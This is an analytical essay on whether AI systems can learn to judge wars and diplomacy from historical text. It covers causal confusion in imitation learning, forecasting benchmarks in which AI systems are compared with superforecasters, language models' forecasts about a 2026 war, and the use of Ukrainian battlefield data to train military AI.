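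Offline reinforcement learning would need a record of each decision and its results. A StarCraft recording contains everything a player saw and did, but military archives omit some of what commanders saw and did, so confounding could mislead a system trained on those archives. There have also been far too few wars for the formulas above to guarantee much.

The historical record has the least evidence about the decisions with the highest stakes. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so the record contains no results for most of the decisions a government would face in one. A cautious offline method would avoid launching nuclear weapons because it had no evidence that launching them worked. But it would have just as little evidence about how to respond if the other side launched first.

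Even with a better record, a government would struggle to know which training method to trust. Mathieu and colleagues trained their programs only on records of past games but tested them in new ones, and found that some respected methods were useless in StarCraft. A general staff with several systems trained on military history could compare them in war games, but it would have to fight a real war to find out whether the system that did best in the games was any good in practice.

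## Can reading about other people's actions replace acting?

A diplomat who studies old negotiations may notice that ultimatums usually worked. But if earlier diplomats threatened only opponents who were about to give way, their success doesn't show what issuing an ultimatum tomorrow would achieve. Similarly, well-informed generals can make attacking look wiser than it is, because they tend to attack when they are likely to win.

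Statisticians write the first quantity, which comes from observation, as P(result | action) and the second, which describes an intervention, as P(result | do(action)). The "do" means that someone sets the action from outside, regardless of the circumstances that would normally have led to it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an imitator can perform as well as the expert if no hidden factor influenced both the expert's choices and their results. Otherwise there is no such guarantee.

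### Learning from the wrong cue

Suppose two neural networks learn to drive by copying a person. One sees only the road, while the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the recorded braking almost perfectly. When it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light won't come on until it brakes.

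De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give this example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They tested the idea on video games by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. In Pong, networks that could see this action predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than networks that couldn't, but they scored worse when they played. The paper also cites another team's driving simulation, in which one imitator received a history of the car's recent path and another did not. The imitator with the history predicted recorded driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

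Political archives contain many signals like the brake light. A government that has decided on air strikes often brings its embassy staff home first. A system that learned to predict cabinet decisions from daily reports might learn to order strikes only after an evacuation. If it then made the decisions itself, it might wait for an evacuation that nobody had a reason to begin. Giving it more documents could add more misleading cues.

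De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network that could rely on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the network play or by asking the expert about selected situations. Both methods need information from outside the record. Another approach uses knowledge of which variables affect which. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), ordinary imitators almost never succeeded when hidden conditions changed after training, while those that adjusted for causes kept much more of their performance. Engineers can often work out these causes in a robot, but they are harder to establish in history, where scholars still disagree about what caused the First World War.

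### Mistaking one's own move for evidence

A language model that acts can also treat its own actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen in a system trained to predict an expert's actions. An invented negotiation illustrates how.

A model has learned from transcripts of talks between governments. In half of the talks the other side was desperate for a deal, and in the other half it was firm. The diplomats knew which it was from secret intelligence that isn't in the transcripts. In each round, they issued an ultimatum 90% of the time if the other side was desperate and 10% of the time if it was firm. Desperate governments refused 40% of ultimatums, hoping for better terms, and firm ones refused 80%.

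The model now takes a diplomat's place, but has no intelligence about the other government. It predicts a 50% chance that an ultimatum comes next, and happens to produce one. It then reads the transcript, including its own ultimatum, as if a real diplomat had written it. Since nine out of ten recorded ultimatums went to desperate governments, it concludes that this government is 90% likely to be desperate. But it chose the ultimatum at random, so the correct probability is still 50%.

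The other side refuses. A firm government is twice as likely to refuse as a desperate one, so the correct probability that this one is desperate falls to 33%. The model's estimate falls only to 82%, and it will probably threaten again. If it does and is refused again, the correct probability falls to 20%, but the model's estimate rises to 95% because it counts its own threat as evidence of desperation and gives that more weight than the refusal.

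If θ is the other side's situation, *a* the model's action and *o* the reply, the mistaken calculation is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

and the correct one is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The mistake is to include P(a | θ), the chance that an informed diplomat would have made that move.

Ortega and colleagues show the effect with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25% each. They gave a model the habits of an expert who usually picks the best machine, but didn't tell it which machine that was. In one run of 20 rounds, the model chose a bad machine 19 times and won five times. In another, it mostly stayed with a different bad machine. When the model treated its past choices as interventions, it tried more machines and settled on the best one in all three runs shown.

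The problem fades if the other side's behaviour soon reveals its situation, or if the transcripts include what the diplomats knew. More transcripts of the same kind would not help, even if they covered every possible sequence of moves, because they would still leave out the diplomats' intelligence. Ortega and colleagues propose asking an expert who knows the hidden facts what they would do in each situation the system gets into, but an archive can't supply answers to new questions like these.

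Training language models on the results of their own actions should reduce the problem in the tasks they practise. Longer reasoning seems to help with a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total and planted mistakes in their earlier answers. The more mistakes the models saw, the more they made, and larger models were no better at resisting this. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected. Reasoning lets a model recheck a sum, but it can't recover an intelligence report the model never saw. At best, the model can keep in mind that the diplomats it learned from had such a report.

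### Learning to experiment by reading

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to be a scientist just from a textbook about other people's experiments. They found that reading can teach more than the failures above suggest.

In the simplest test, each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a new random pattern of causes and effects. An expert program changed each variable in turn and measured the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its findings to choose the best action. The learner only imitated recordings of this expert.

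In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act in episodes where E depended mainly on D. It experimented, found the link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than those made by simple rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever experiment had given the best result.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which one hidden feature (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, but one of the three features was not the answer in any of them. Chinchilla could still discover through experiments that this feature was the answer in a new game, provided the examples included explanations or reasoning.

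These results depended on favourable conditions. The recordings showed deliberate experiments and their outcomes, and the learner could run experiments of its own before it had to succeed. The five-variable learner also had an unlimited supply of recordings, and there were no feedback loops between the variables.

Lampinen's result is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' because the recording showed the expert discovering everything it needed. The diplomats in the negotiation example, however, learned whom to threaten from a source the transcripts left out. A reader can learn far more from an expert's decisions when the record also shows how the expert found out what to do.

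Strategists run small experiments too. A minister leaks a possible concession to a newspaper to see how the other side reacts, and a general sends out a patrol to find out where the enemy will shoot. A model that has read about many such probes might learn to design its own.

Language models have not been very good at this in tests. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to decide how to protect the parts of a drone. Each model could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before choosing a final design. In one scenario, a working antenna gives the drone away to the enemy, so most of the drones that return have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna gets more drones shot down, even though the damage makes it seem sensible.

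With the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, 68% of drones survived, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the causes. The models tried too few designs and sometimes abandoned good ones they had found. Almost all of them had surely read about Abraham Wald, the statistician who warned in the Second World War against armouring bombers where the returning planes had been hit. Knowing the story did not reliably help them recognise a similar problem. But Claude Opus 4.5 is about a year old, and later models may do better.

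### What a log of moves leaves out

A log of the Cuban missile crisis would list a blockade, some letters and the withdrawal of the missiles. The tapes and memos also contain reasons, rejected options, explanations and arguments about what might have happened.

Someone who imitates an action can be misled by not knowing a fact behind it, and a stated reason can supply that fact. If a diplomat writes that an ultimatum will work because the other side has run out of money, a reader learns when to use one and what to check first. Rejected options show what else people thought possible, and often what they expected to happen. Stated reasons help only if they are the real ones, however, and Robert Kennedy's memoir gives a misleading account of his own reasons.

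Explanations can even teach a learner something that the results leave unclear. Lampinen and colleagues trained learners on scenes where the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the learners could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Learners that also had to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that predicted explanations about texture chose by texture. But they would presumably have followed a wrong explanation just as readily. A model that learned about the Eastern Front from German generals' memoirs could make the same kind of mistake.

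Arguments about what might have happened are harder to use, because nobody tried the alternative. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) tested how much trying alternatives helps. A small language model that imitated experts on a shopping website succeeded in 47% of tasks. Its success rate fell to 25% when it also learned from its own explanations of why the experts' choices were right, written without trying other actions. The rate was 58% when the model tried other actions first and based its explanations on what happened. A good historian's explanations would be much better than a small model's, so the drop does not show that written explanations are useless.

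### Does human data have a ceiling?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI needs to move beyond human writing. They think imitation can reach human competence in many fields but probably can't go far beyond it in most of them. They expect future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

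They also argue that when people rate an AI's answers without seeing what the answers lead to, the AI can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. The European military staffs that trusted in the offensive in 1914 would probably have given low ratings to a plan that relied on trenches and waiting.

Silver and Sutton also argue that text contains the mistakes its writers shared. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ideas by testing them against the world. They write that without such tests, an AI becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

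Their best example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more with the help of a proof checker. AI has since made much more progress in mathematics, which supports their view for problems where answers are easy to check. They concede that earlier game-playing programs did not progress from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended real problems. For those problems they propose measurable rewards, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. A state could likewise measure territory or votes, but the results would come slowly and reflect much besides its own decisions.

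According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy agreed with some of Sutton's criticism of language models but doubted that the Go programs prove much, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules. Toby Ord makes a different objection in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A long task that ends in success or failure gives a model at most one bit of information, even if the model wrote a million words or word fragments along the way. By Ord's rough estimate, training on such outcomes yields about a millionth as much information as learning to predict text with the same computing power. The problem is worse in war because a result can take years, so text is valuable there even if it is biased.

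In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation gives a model reasonable first guesses, so it succeeds often enough to learn from experience. Sutton disagreed. In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, a necessary stage on the way to something better. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support Patel on this point, because reinforcement learning worked worst when they started it without any training on demonstrations.

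Their method, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, also offers a compromise. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the model tries several other actions and learns from what follows, without anyone scoring the results. This beat imitation in all eight environments they tested. On the shopping site, it did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. But the model has to return to the same situation to try something else, which is impossible in a war.

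Silver and Sutton are right that ideas must be tested against the world, but the learner doesn't always have to do the testing. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits largely from Tycho Brahe's observations, and neither of them could experiment on the planets. This worked because planets, unlike governments, don't choose their paths using secret information or change course when someone predicts their movements.

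### What has to come from acting

Reading can teach strategists the practical side of war and help them forecast what other people will do. It can also suggest options and ways to test an opponent.

No archive can show whether a government is desperate or bluffing in a current negotiation, and none shows how governments respond to ultimatums from an AI. Governments might take an AI's threats less seriously than a president's, or more seriously if they thought the AI couldn't back down. An AI would also need feedback to learn which of its judgments to trust.

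An AI might not need much experience of acting. In the negotiation example, two refusals lowered the correct estimate from 50% to 20%. An AI that had read widely, and remembered which moves were its own, could learn a great deal about an opponent during its first real negotiation. But it would learn little from the other side's replies about consequences that take years to appear, such as whether a humiliating settlement will lead to another war. For those, it would have to rely on the same historical record as everyone else.

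## How well do language models judge real wars and politics?

A language model trained on thousands of books about past crises can write a convincing analysis of the next one. To test whether the analysis is any good, researchers ask the model to predict events, then compare its predictions with what happens.

Questions about the past are a poor test of a model's judgment, because the model may already have read the answers. A model that learned from text written up to 2025 has read who won the American election of 2024, so if someone asks it to estimate the candidates' chances as of October 2024, it may just remember the result. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a remembered answer is no evidence of how the model would do on a new question. Telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the result doesn't reliably solve the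 problem, as Li, Li and Zhou note in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026). Events that happen after a model's training are therefore the best test of what it learned from text.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of these tests use the Brier score, as the Good Judgment Project did, but they count the error on only one of the two outcomes, which halves the numbers. For a yes-or-no question the score is

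B = (p − y)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting a month scores 0.09 if it lasts and 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecast of *p* scores on average

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

When the ceasefire's true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 90% scores 0.25, which is no better than always answering 50%, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate. No forecaster can reduce the first part of the formula, q(1 − q), because it comes from luck.

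### Level with superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test of AI forecasters called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, half of them about data series, such as share prices or ACLED's counts of violent events. The other half come from forecasting sites, including prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute compares the AI systems' forecasts with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

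In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. The best system, Cassi AI's, also scored better than the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern unusual events. It adds that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

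Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone. The AI systems have kept improving and have answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

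The other main objection is that language models have not clearly beaten the market prices supplied with the questions. A market price works as a forecast, since a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%. ForecastBench's questions come with the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 did significantly worse than that price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

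Ordinary models also do much better when they are given the price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. The institute's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the leading systems, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

The superforecasters also saw market prices, so the AI systems' access to those prices doesn't make the comparison unfair. It does weaken the case that the systems understand politics, because a model can do well by relying on market prices. A government deciding whether to launch a secret operation would have no market price to consult.

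### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that avoid much of this. Its ten professional forecasters compete at the same time as the AI systems (bots). Metaculus hides the professionals' predictions from the bots, then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals |
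|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of, for example, 57% when the professionals gave it 70%. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, equivalent to 70% against 69.8%. The p-value was 0.935, so this is practically no evidence that the professionals were better. However, four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the top ten bots, so adding weaker forecasters to the average hurt it.

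Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it has about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections and whether the United States will attack Iran. An AI won the Cup for the first time in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

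Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, and the Cup rewards diligence as well as accuracy. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's simpler bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. The 32 who beat it had been about as diligent, since they and the bot were all among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Diligence is an advantage in political forecasting, however. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he now thinks they are close. To answer one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. He has come to believe that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis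 would take them too long, and that an AI can do the analysis.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

These results bear on a prediction in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found the errors in the civil war models. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They argued that chance limits how well anyone can forecast and that good human forecasters are already near that limit.

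The prediction that bots would not outperform professional forecasters has held so far, because the bots have only drawn level. But they were far behind when the prediction was made, and they caught up within about a year. The headline results also mix politics and war with economics, sport and weather, so they don't settle a claim about geopolitics. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many forecasters expect AI to struggle with geopolitical questions, where data are sparse. Models also seem to do worse on conflicts that get little press coverage. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) should help, because it puts three AI companies' predictions beside those of experts and the Metaculus community.

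Even with separate scores, a modest AI lead would be hard to detect. Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%, and an AI forecasts 70% while a team of people forecasts 60%. The AI's Brier score would average 0.21 and the team's 0.22, where lower is better. On a single question, the AI's score would be better by 0.07 if the event happened and worse by 0.13 if it didn't. Because these differences are much larger than the average lead of 0.01, it would take about 660 independent questions to detect that lead reliably. The spring tournament compared the two sides on 99 questions on all kinds of subjects.

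The scores would therefore look similar even if the AI were always exactly right. Whether ten percentage points is a "meaningful" advantage depends on how people use the forecasts. That advantage would hardly matter for one decision, but a government that based hundreds of decisions on such estimates would gain a lot from being right.

### Five models in a real war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Li and colleagues tested how five language models, all trained before the war began, judged its early stages. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions, such as whether Iran would retaliate and whether gas prices would rise. For each question, a model received up to about 120,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of news from before the relevant moment, explained its reasoning and gave a probability. The researchers gave each event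 at least a week to happen.

Some of the models' reasoning was good. On the eve of the attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the American military build-up had gone so far that President Trump would find it hard to back down. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva and thought the build-up might be a way to get a better deal. Before the first strikes, all the models expected a fairly quick resolution. A week into the war, they expected a fragile pause after a month or two and no lasting settlement until much later.

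Li and colleagues scored each answer as one minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A model that always forecast 50% would score 0.50.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread of the war to other countries and nuclear sites | 13 | 0.67 |
| Iran's leadership and diplomacy | 7 | 0.67 |

The models did worst on three questions from 3 March, when nine countries were already involved in the war. The models predicted that it would spread further, and their average score was 0.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35 on these questions, well below the score for always answering 50%.

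This pattern fits the view that models are better at tracing the effects of a closed gas plant than at predicting what a frightened government will do. But the evidence is weak, because all 42 questions concern one war. If the errors on those questions have a correlation of 0.2, they provide less information than five independent questions would. There was also no human team for comparison.

The scoring rule also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says it is certain scores 0.70. Li and colleagues recognise that assertive models may look better than they are, and they treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning. But good reasoning is easier to recognise after the event, because a well-argued case for the wrong outcome can sound just as good beforehand.

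### Practice for forecasters

AI can get quick feedback from forecasting that it can't get from war, because prediction markets settle thousands of small questions every month. Each result can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model this way. It was at least as accurate as o1, then one of OpenAI's best models. They estimated that betting on the small model's forecasts would have returned more than 10% on the test questions.

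In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let their model search for its own evidence during training. They used 2,113 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, 40% of them about politics. To keep answers from leaking, they blocked betting sites, removed pages dated after the forecast and had another AI check the remaining pages. The model's reward was one minus its Brier score.

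On 265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better). Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as a small model overtaking the best ones. The market's prices, which they hid from the models, scored 0.189.

The test was hard because it left out questions that traders considered nearly settled and allowed only three searches per question. Newer models might also do better. Still, the results suggest that models without access to market prices could add little on questions that divided the crowd. Training most reliably improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, and the average mismatch fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. The model seems to have learned more about how confident to be than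 about what would happen.

Rewards based on results can also reinforce poor reasoning. One question asked whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The trained model cited evidence such as Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and the state of relations around the 2024 election, but not the war that had begun in February. It gave a probability of 20%, and because no meeting took place, it got an excellent score of 0.04. Such luck should mostly cancel out over thousands of questions, but 2,113 questions isn't very many.

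One way to reduce the noise is to train on market prices instead of results. The result of an event with a 70% chance is either yes or no, while its price in a busy market may be close to 70%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) found that prices from heavily traded markets worked better as a training signal. But a model that learns to match the market will also learn the mistakes that traders share.

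*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training a model on questions that were still open when it made its forecasts. The developers had to wait for the answers, but the model couldn't look them up. An AI wrote some of the questions after reading about 800 websites, and these were set to resolve within three to seven days. This method can produce any number of questions, but they all come from the same few months of history.

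Practice of this kind is least useful for the rarest events. Suppose the chance of war between two nuclear powers is 0.1% a month, and a model's forecast is 1%. This error worsens its expected Brier score by less than 0.0001, so training would hardly correct it. Over ten years, however, a 0.1% monthly chance means an 11% chance of war, and a 1% monthly chance means 70%.

Past frequencies also mislead when the world changes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Alexander cites this as an example of the best forecasters underestimating the speed of AI progress.

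### Models that have never heard of the First World War

Researchers could test a model on old crises, without waiting for new ones, if it had no knowledge of later events. Telling a modern model to write as if it lived in the past doesn't seem to be enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that current models wrote unconvincing period prose when given this instruction. That is a test of style, but a model that can't avoid modern language when imitating the past would probably also use modern knowledge in its forecasts.

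The alternative is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents similar models trained on old Polish texts. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with knowledge cutoffs at various dates between 1913 and 1946. ChronoGPT, another family, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

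Researchers could give TypewriterLM the newspapers of July 1914 and ask whether Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia would lead to a general war. They could ask the 2002 version of ChronoGPT how long American troops would stay in Iraq. With enough such models, they could test forecasts on hundreds of crises and compare the forecasts with what diplomats expected at the time.

Models trained only on old text are small and are trained on far less text than modern ones, because not enough old text survives in digital form to train a model like GPT-6. A poor result would therefore be hard to interpret. If such a model failed to predict the First World War, the war might have been unpredictable, or the model might not have been intelligent enough. A good result would mean more, provided that no later text had got into the training data. For example, a digitized Victorian book might include a modern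 preface that mentions the war.

### From forecasting to choosing

Suppose a model correctly estimates a 20% chance that a country's neighbour will invade it this year. The country's government is deciding whether to mobilise the army. Mobilising might deter the neighbour and cut the chance to 10%, or frighten it and raise the chance to 40%. The government can't tell from the 20% forecast which effect mobilising would have.

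The government needs a conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if it takes a certain action. These forecasts are harder to score because the government either mobilises or doesn't, and nobody learns whether the forecast for the other choice was right. Alexander writes that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In late 2026, experts at the institute thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters and were preparing a new test.

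Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to bad decisions. If governments usually mobilise when they expect an attack, invasions will be more common after mobilisation, whether or not mobilising provokes them. This is confounding again, and prediction markets have the same problem because they can pay out only on what people observe. Alexander suggests that an AI could estimate the chances for every combination of likely hidden causes. This would be too much work for people, since ten yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 estimates. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works.

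The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building and defending a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure its effect. This would show whether a model can tell causes from coincidences in the game, but not whether it understands real governments, which don't follow a game's rules.

Researchers also use simulations and games to measure how well models choose winning actions. Models did poorly in the drone design test and in military scenarios with missing information. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave leading models an hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs.

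Those people had much longer than an hour, and writing a program to play a game is different from making each decision in it. The models could also play practice games during the hour. The best predictor of a model's score was how much it practised against the strongest opponents.

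## Can the small, frequent parts of a conflict stand in for the whole?

Nobody can practise a whole war, but a single war contains millions of engagements, from an artillery duel to a drone strike on one truck, and a peace process contains hundreds of meetings. These events repeat often enough for an AI to learn from its mistakes. If it became superhuman at all of them, it might not need to practise whole wars.

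### How small advantages add up

Suppose the side that wins more engagements wins the war, and one army has a 51% chance of winning each engagement. With 100 engagements, that army wins the war about 58% of the time. With 10,000, it wins about 98% of the time, so a tiny advantage in each engagement nearly decides the war.

This calculation assumes that the engagements are independent, but in a real war they share the same commanders, supplies and plan, so a bad plan or a fuel shortage would hurt the army everywhere at once. If the results had a correlation of 0.01, then by the formula for correlated results, 10,000 engagements would be equivalent to 99 independent ones, and the army's chance of winning the war would fall back to about 58%.

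Games offer evidence for both sides. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second and won largely by calculating the next several moves more reliably, although Kasparov understood long-term plans better. But in 2017 the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four StarCraft programs in a row, even though they could give thousands of commands a minute to his few hundred.

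Skill at the small parts of a conflict is most valuable when success in them reliably predicts success in the whole. In chess, capturing a piece usually helps a player win, so a program that is good at short exchanges will usually play well. In StarCraft, though, a player can win a skirmish while the opponent builds a larger economy elsewhere.

### What battlefield data teach

Ukraine's armed forces record targets and strikes in DELTA, a digital map of the battlefield. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day* that troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026. It would take about 1,500 years of wars to supply the 780 trials needed to detect a ten-point advantage, but Ukraine logs that many drone strikes in less than three hours. The logged strikes are all hits, so a fair comparison would also need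 the misses. A module added to DELTA in early 2026 should help, because it records how drone missions performed.

The ministry's Avengers AI Labs platform uses some of this material to train AI. It has 5 million labelled video frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. A system trained on these frames analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, though the 70% figure does not account for false alarms. DELTA carries more than 75,000 feeds a day, so the system seems to analyse about one in twenty. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, has given more than 100 Ukrainian companies data such as images of Shahed drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging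 Brave1 Dataroom*.

Britain became the first foreign country with access to Avengers AI Labs under an agreement signed on 24 August 2026, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, and that British companies can't download them. Denmark announced access on 17 November, according to the newspaper B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026). The delay matters little for recognising a tank but more for anything that depends on current drones, which the UK government estimated in 2025 were changing every six weeks on average.

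The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*). Frames from the same flight often show the same target in the same light. If there were 50,000 flights with 100 frames each, and frames from the same flight had a correlation of 0.5, the 5 million frames would be worth about 100,000 independent ones, which is still plenty for learning what a tank looks like from above.

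Battlefield data can also help predict attacks. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a model that uses past attacks and the weather to forecast what types of drones Russia will send, where and when. A second tool, now in trials, ranks plans for using artillery. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also wants to build systems that predict enemy actions and model possible responses (*Artificial intelligence in warfare*). Britain is considering using the Avengers data for "decision support" as well as for identifying targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

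These tools help with choices inside a battle. The data contain very few examples of larger decisions, such as when to open a front. Ukraine opened one in Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and had lost nearly all the ground it took by the following spring. Drones filmed much of the fighting, but all the footage came from one decision to invade, and none of it shows what would have happened if those brigades had stayed in eastern Ukraine. A government deciding when to settle a war would also learn nothing about that choice from 5 million pictures of tanks and drones.

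### Breaking crises into moves

Researchers have divided written accounts of diplomatic crises into individual moves. For the ICBe (International Crisis Behavior Events) dataset, coders go through the International Crisis Behavior project's crisis summaries sentence by sentence and record who was involved, whether someone thought, said or did something, and whether it raised or lowered tensions. They can also record one move inside another, such as an offer to remove missiles from Cuba if the United States removes its missiles from Turkey. By contrast, an older dataset describes the entire Cuban missile crisis as a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate.

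*What is Escalation?* (2024) combined the work of expert coders with that of a language model. This raised the number of events from 9,358 to 15,487, which the paper calls a 65% increase in sample size. But the events came from the same 475 crises. If events in the same crisis have a correlation of 0.2, the original set was equivalent to about 1,970 independent events and the larger one to about 2,120, an increase of only 7%. For questions about how crises end, there are still at most 475 cases.

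AlphaGo's developers ran into this problem in 2016 when they trained a network to predict the winner from every position in a collection of human games. Positions from the same game look alike and share one result, so the network memorised the results. Its error on new games was about twice its error on the games it had seen. The developers solved the problem by having the program play 30 million new games and using only one position from each, but historians can't do the same because they can't produce new crises.

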